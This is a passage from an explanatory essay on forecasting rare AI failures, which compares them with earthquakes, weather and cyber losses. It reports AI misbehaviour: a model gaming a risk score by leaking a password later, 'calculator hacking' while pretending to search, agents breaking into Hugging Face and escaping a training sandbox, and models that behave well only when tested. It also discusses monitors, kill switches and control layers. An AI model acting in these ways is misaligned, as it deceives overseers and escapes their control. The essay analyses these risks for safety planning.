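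In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separated the forecast's error into parts. Random noise in the top scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can err in either direction. The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set. If one query in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 queries will contain none 90% of the time, but a million uses will contain about 100. No curve fitted to the other queries can reveal the problem, just as a record of earthquakes on known faults is little help in predicting earthquakes on an unmapped fault.

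Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time, perhaps because all the queries on each topic came from one set of instructions. Real users' prompts are more varied, so WildChat is probably the better guide to what a developer would face.

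Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, making the typical error roughly eight times smaller. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

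### Estimating small probabilities directly

Researchers can avoid some of this extrapolation with importance sampling. They draw samples from an altered process that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and an altered copy gives it once in 100. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as one thousandth of a failure. A thousand samples from the copy would contain about ten such answers, so the estimated failure rate would be 10 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000.

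Angell and colleagues made such copies by adding a vector to a model's internal numbers to push it away from refusing. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling also showed that a single answer can be misleading. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random samples per question, it complied at least once with 74%.

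Failures can also be concentrated in a few inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The researchers learned which values caused failures and sampled them more often, which reduced the number of samples they needed by a factor of up to 156. This works only if the search finds those values.

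In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center looked for ways to estimate the probability of a failure without needing to find one. The task is to estimate how likely a given model is to produce a certain output, given an exact description of its inputs, and they called it low-probability estimation. They used language models with one to four layers and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, but let each method run the model only 65,536 times.

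The paper's main alternative to importance sampling takes the list of internal numbers the model computes for each sample just before it outputs a token, and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real sample did.

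Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, yet estimating the output's probability is easy, because hashes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret cue might pose the same difficulty. Wu and Hilton's experiments, in which they predicted single tokens in random text, are far from that case.

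Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that combining the parts as if they were independent tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest outcomes. They offer a less biased method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At every stage, the method keeps the samples closest to the event and generates variations on them. Which method is better depends on which errors do more harm. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe may prefer the first method because it tends to overestimate the risk.

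Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also work in stages, but their method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. They used artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution against reading the results as rates in real use.

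### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has tested forecasts of misbehaviour made from real users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write its own. They used another model to count bad replies in 20 categories, then compared the rates with those after release. Models are also less likely to behave differently in this kind of test, because the conversations look like ordinary use.

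They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

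The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

Common kinds of misbehaviour can therefore be forecast roughly, like the weather, one release ahead. The method is of little use for very rare kinds, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

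### How severe the failures are

A failure rate counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling equally. Jason Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to account for severity by applying the Gutenberg-Richter formula to factual errors. Wang asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions each and had other models rate the severity of every error in half-point steps, up to 4. Two models had the same error rate, 58.6%, but b-values of 0.66 and 1.12, which means that each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for the first model and 13 times rarer for the second.

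Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, as small earthquakes help predict the rate of large ones. The forecast was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, but models made more errors on hard questions at every level of severity, and their results on easy questions couldn't predict how many more.

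Another weakness of the earthquake comparison here is that magnitude reflects a physical quantity, whereas these scores are judgements on a scale that stops at 4. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the ranking of the models by b-value changed almost completely. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models.

Records of real incidents have the same weakness. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes three commonly used collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. Each defines an incident differently, and all depend on what people choose to report. The MIT AI Incident Tracker had 1,498 incidents in June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). That would be enough to fit the tail of a loss distribution if each record included a measured loss,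 but the tracker has only ratings. An incident rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but the ratings don't show how many times worse, and estimating a tail exponent requires those ratios.

Severe cases are also scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of incidents with autonomous vehicles were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated substantial. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes another collection, which draws on hundreds of millions of news records and groups reports of the same event into incidents. But this collection also sorts severity into categories instead of measuring losses. For now, AI incident records don't support fitting a tail to the distribution of severity.

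### Cyber losses and wars

Cyber attacks are the closest hazard to AI failures that has a measurable size, such as the number of people whose data leaked. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost per event. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) gives 0.74 for a different count of victims. Both exponents are close to the one for earthquake energy, and low enough that the average event size depends on the largest possible event.

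But the exponent may change over time. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that for hacks it fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. A breach 1,000 times larger is about 90 times rarer with an exponent of 0.65, but only about 11 times rarer with 0.35. Even a perfect fit to the early data would have badly underestimated the later risk of enormous breaches. A log-normal and a power law with an upper limit fitted the later data equally well, so the shape of the tail is uncertain too.

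Financial losses are harder to count than victims. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) had known losses for only 3,978 of 84,373 incidents, or about 5%. If victims tend to disclose losses only when they are large, even a model that fits those cases well would misrepresent the rest.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman could not tell whether the sizes of wars follow a power law or a log-normal distribution, but both have tails heavy enough that a long peace is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that wars as large as the two world wars came at random, twice a century on average. An 80-year gap between them would still occur about 20% of the time. A few years without a major AI failure would be much weaker evidence, especially as the systems and their uses keep changing.

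### Hazard analysis and its missing inputs

Seismologists and engineers combine rate and severity in seismic hazard and risk analysis. They estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur, how likely each is to shake a particular site strongly, and how much damage the shaking would do. Then

expected loss per year = sum over all sizes of (rate × chance of strong shaking × damage)

Here is an invented example for one building, in a region where the Gutenberg-Richter b-value is 1:

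| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Chance of strong shaking at the site | Damage if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.9 | 1% | $1 million | $9,000 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.09 | 5% | $3 million | $13,500 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.009 | 20% | $10 million | $18,000 |

The total is $40,500 a year, and the rarest earthquakes account for the largest part. An insurer can use this to set a premium.

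For AI, developers have part of the first input, because they know how many queries their models receive and methods like OpenAI's give rough rates for common misbehaviour. They know much less about the second, how often a failure leads to harm. The best figures are for software flaws, of which attackers exploit about 1.4%, but that rate can't be used to estimate, for example, how often bad medical advice injures someone. The third input, the loss from each kind of harm, is mostly missing, and so is any equivalent of the maximum fault length, which would limit the worst case.

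More basically, AI failures are not independent. Millions of people use the same model, so one newly discovered flaw can cause many failures at once. Suppose one model makes about 1,000 unrelated errors a year, each costing $1,000. Another has a hidden flaw with a 1% chance of being discovered each year. If it is discovered, attackers will exploit it 100,000 times, also at $1,000 each. Both models have an expected loss of $1 million a year. Losses from the first will be close to that amount every year, while losses from the second will be zero in most years and $100 million in a year when attackers exploit the flaw.

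## What each class implies for monitoring

An insurer can turn an expected loss into a premium, but a developer has to decide whether to act on the risk, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or stopping a training run. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions.

### When a forecast justifies action

The rule comes from the cost-loss model, which dates back to the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives a modern account. Protecting against an event costs C, whether or not the event happens. Anyone who doesn't protect loses L if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is worth its cost when

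p > C / L

If protection costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/50, or 2%. At 1%, doing nothing costs 0.5 on average, so it is cheaper than acting. At 4%, doing nothing costs 2 on average, so acting is cheaper.

With a threshold this low, most alarms will be false. Someone who acts on every 3% forecast will act needlessly 97 times in 100 and still be better off. Low thresholds seem to be common. Richardson cites ratios of 2% to 5% for fruit growers, 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. Because thresholds differ so much, forecasters help more people by publishing the probability than by issuing a single warning.

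The model also shows why a forecast that changes with conditions is worth more than a fixed rate. With a fixed rate, a user can only choose to protect every day or never. Suppose the event happens on 1% of days. A user with a threshold of 2% who knows only that rate will never protect, and will lose an average of 0.5 a day. A better forecaster might identify the tenth of days when the chance is 8%, which leaves a chance of about 0.2% on the others. Protecting only on the risky days costs an average of 0.1 a day, and events on the other days cost another 0.1, so the total falls to 0.2.

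The rule needs accurate probabilities, which weather centres can check and correct for bias. Forecasts of rare AI failures can be off by a factor of ten or more, so the true probability behind an estimate of 2% might be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Richardson adds that the simple model assumes users can quantify the loss and care only about their average expense in the long run. Those assumptions suit a fruit grower who faces frost every spring, but they fit a catastrophe poorly because nobody can average the loss over many catastrophes.

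### Lead time and safety margins

A developer can monitor a weather-like quantity the way a weather service would, by running the same tests at regular intervals, recording its forecasts beforehand, and publishing the errors once the results are in. Good forecasts also make anomalies easier to spot. If a developer's loss forecasts are normally within 0.2%, a run whose loss is 1% off its forecast may well have a bug or a data problem.

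For capability trends, the developer needs to know how long it has before models reach some threshold:

time left = doublings to the threshold × doubling time

Suppose that safeguards must be ready by the time models can complete a four-week task, and that today's best model can manage a one-week task. The threshold is two doublings away. With METR's time horizons now doubling about every 3.6 months, that gives the developer 7.2 months. But Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of its trend in cyber ability, and a surprise of that size would leave the developer less than a week. (The two figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration.)

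An outdated trend can do as much damage as a surprise. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported in March 2025, the same two doublings would take 14 months, so a developer still using that figure would think it had about twice as long as it did.

The cost-loss rule can help set a safety margin. Suppose the safeguards take three months to build, and the errors in the developer's past forecasts of when models will reach a threshold follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four months. If the developer starts work 7.2 months before it expects models to reach the threshold, there is about a 15% chance that they will reach it before the safeguards are ready. To cut that chance to 2%, the developer has to start about 11 months ahead, when the best model can manage tasks that take little more than two working days.

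Even that margin is probably too small, because it assumes that models are as likely to be late as early, and recent progress has mostly come sooner than forecast. If a developer's forecasts have put events three months too late on average, it should add three months to the margin. Waiting for more data is also risky. With tests every three months, only two more results would arrive in the 7.2 months, and the second would leave just over a month to act.

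### How seismologists manage without predictions

Seismologists can't predict when an earthquake will come, so engineers rely on permanent protection, such as a stronger frame that a building's owner pays for once. Hazard maps show how strong the shaking could be in each place, and building codes require new buildings to withstand it. US hazard maps commonly show the level of shaking that a site has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years. By the formula used earlier for San Francisco, this is a rate of −ln(0.98)/50 per year, or about once in 2,500 years.

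The chance of a larger earthquake rises after a first shock, and authorities can respond with measures that make sense even when that chance is small. Suppose that southern California's 6% chance of a larger earthquake within five days also holds after a magnitude 5 earthquake. If b is 1, about one in ten of those larger earthquakes will reach magnitude 6, so the chance of one that large in the next five days is about 0.6%. This is far too low to justify evacuating a city, but it may well justify parking fire engines outdoors, which costs almost nothing and keeps a collapsing station from trapping them.

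Italian officials got this wrong in 2009 in the central city of L'Aquila. Months of small earthquakes had frightened residents, and a local technician was claiming to predict larger ones from radon measurements. A government commission of experts met in the city on 31 March, and around that time a senior civil protection official said on television that the situation was favourable because the small shocks were releasing energy. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims said the reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors that night instead of sleeping outside, as local people often did after a tremor.

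The official was wrong because small earthquakes release too little energy to prevent a large one. Each step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32, so it takes about 32,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6. Small earthquakes also make a large one somewhat more likely. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but officials could have said that the odds were low but higher than usual, and let residents decide whether to sleep outdoors. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, but two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. An AI company would make a mistake similar to the official's if it took a series of minor incidents as evidence that a major one was unlikely.

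Once an earthquake has begun, seismologists can give some places a few seconds' warning. The fastest waves do little damage and travel at about 6 kilometres per second, while the more destructive ones travel at about 3.5. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves and send out an electronic alert. The strong shaking takes about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If detecting the waves and sending the alert take 10 seconds, people have about 19 seconds to slow a train or crawl under a table. A town 20 kilometres away gets no warning, because the destructive waves reach it in about six seconds, before the alert does.

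### Safeguards that don't need a date

Safeguards that are always on are the closest thing AI has to a building code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four overlapping layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If each layer failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But a model that can get past one layer is probably better than most models at getting past the others, so all four would likely fail together more often than that.

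OpenAI also releases its models in stages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model goes from isolated research to employees and then to the public, and must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI regards even the move to employees as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

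Staged release gives developers time to find problems and limits how large an incident can be. A flaw in a model that 1,000 people use can't directly harm a million users. This limit matters most when harm is heavy-tailed. If harm per incident had a tail exponent of 0.7, as Maillart and Sornette found for leaked identities, making the largest possible incident 1,000 times smaller would make the average one about eight times smaller, even if incidents happened just as often. With a tail exponent of 3, the same reduction would barely change the average.

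Limiting the number of users doesn't help when the model itself attacks someone else's systems. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under internal testing, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the one mainly responsible was a research model that the company didn't plan to release.

After that incident, OpenAI took extra precautions, much as authorities do after a first earthquake. SecurityWeek reports that the break-in and worrying test results for the upcoming Astra model led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. After the incident in its own tests, which it reported in August, AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring its tests in real time and reassessed their design before resuming most of them.

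Nobody has shown that AI incidents have aftershocks in the seismological sense. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September as it introduced a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), so some of the apparent cluster may come from people looking harder. A pause after an incident can still make sense, because the underlying flaw remains until someone fixes it, and other models may share it.

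Governments are also starting to require reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. A short deadline is most useful when other developers have the same flaw and still have time to fix it.

Both laws concentrate on the most serious cases, so neither is likely to produce a record like an earthquake catalogue, which includes thousands of small events. OpenAI's own policy is broader. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company investigates failed safeguards even when they cause no harm, and that any employee can propose an incident for publication. Near misses like these could serve as the equivalent of small earthquakes if companies recorded them consistently and agreed on how to measure their size.

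### Stopping a model quickly

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to prevent this. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the approximate timings:

| Event | Time since the agent first got through |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | 12 minutes |
| Staff member acknowledges the alert | 15 minutes |
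| Staff stop the run by hand | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The run should have stopped automatically but did not. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. If this system had been working in September, and the staff member had decided to stop the run on seeing the alert, the incident would have lasted about 16 minutes instead of 160.

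Detection would then have taken most of the time, so further improvement depends mainly on faster alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Some harms happen too quickly for even a perfect alert to prevent, just as strong shaking reaches the towns nearest an earthquake before any warning can. For example, a model could send a stolen file to an outsider in well under 35 seconds.

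Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems. Stan reports that experts doubt a company could shut down a widely used model so easily, because it may run in data centres around the world, some outside the company's control. In September, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Regular checks are sensible because OpenAI's automatic stop failed when the company needed it.

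### When more tests add little

A developer can reduce ordinary uncertainty by running more tests. This doesn't work if the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a developer starts with these beliefs about a new model:

| Possibility | Before testing | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves well everywhere | 80% | 94.1% |
| It misbehaves in 1% of cases, including tests | 15% | less than 0.001% |
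| It misbehaves in real use but never in tests | 5% | 5.9% |

A model that misbehaves in 1% of tests would almost never pass 1,000 in a row, so after 1,000 clean tests the developer can practically rule out such a model. But a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests would both pass every time, so after a million more clean tests, the probability that the model behaves well only in tests would still be 5.9%.

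A different kind of evidence can help even if it is unreliable. Suppose a tool examines the model's internal activity and raises an alarm for 70% of models that behave well only in tests, but also for 10% of models that behave well everywhere. The 5.9% probability that the model behaves well only in tests falls to 2.0% if the tool raises no alarm and rises to 30% if it does. One result from this tool changes the estimate more than a million extra tests would, though running it again adds little if it would repeat the same mistake.

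Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could provide such tools. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI already monitors models with classifiers that check their internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. But the error rates of such tools are hard to measure. Researchers can train a model to behave well only in tests and see whether a tool detects it, but a model that learned this behavior by accident may have different internal activity.

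Evidence can also come from real use, or from outsiders with access to a company's records. METR and Redwood Research each published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to 日本時事新聞. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected. A developer should therefore retest its monitors on every new model, because a detection rate measured on last year's model may no longer hold.

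Different kinds of evidence can be combined in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power. A convincing safety case would need to show which pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason, since a thousand tests that the model can recognize as tests provide little more evidence than one.

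### Thresholds, resilience and early restraint

Capability thresholds in policies for advanced AI depend mainly on tests rather than forecasts. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on capability.

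A developer can set a threshold without predicting when a model will reach it, but the tests must detect the capability in time, and someone must act on the result. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework is a voluntary commitment, although EU law requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. The company therefore has considerable influence over decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate.

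In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor preparing for harm over trying to forecast it. They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They say that AI risk has neither, and that estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, there is no reliable probability to use in the cost-loss rule.

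They recommend resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, stronger defences, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model can affect every application built on it. They also favour more competition and open models, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

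Their objection to probabilities is too broad if it covers every AI risk, because forecasters have checked their predictions of training loss and common misbehaviour against real results. The objection is much stronger for catastrophes, but the cost-loss rule can still be of some use there. If credible estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, a measure that costs less than a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking under every estimate. Incident reporting may well be that cheap. If a measure costs 2% of the loss it would prevent, whether it is worth taking depends on whose estimate one believes.

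A bigger problem for resilience is that society has to survive the first large failure to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, and think most of the risk comes from deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face break-in is a small counterexample, since the model mainly responsible had never been released to the public.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also doubt that anyone can forecast the danger, but they conclude that governments should stop the development of smarter-than-human AI now. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, compares their position with the physicist Leo Szilard's. In 1939 Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The page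 also lists failed forecasts. Between 2021 and 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for general AI from 2049 to 2033. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so that July.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can take precautions without knowing a date, as engineers do when they strengthen buildings against earthquakes. But engineers know roughly how often earthquakes happen and how much damage they do. The case for early restraint rests on the claim that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, and uncertainty about when it will arrive is not evidence either way. If the possible loss is large enough, the cost-loss rule will justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations with infinite losses tend to give absurd results, and they object to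 restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting for agreement is the greater danger, because there may be no clear warning until it is too late for governments to act.
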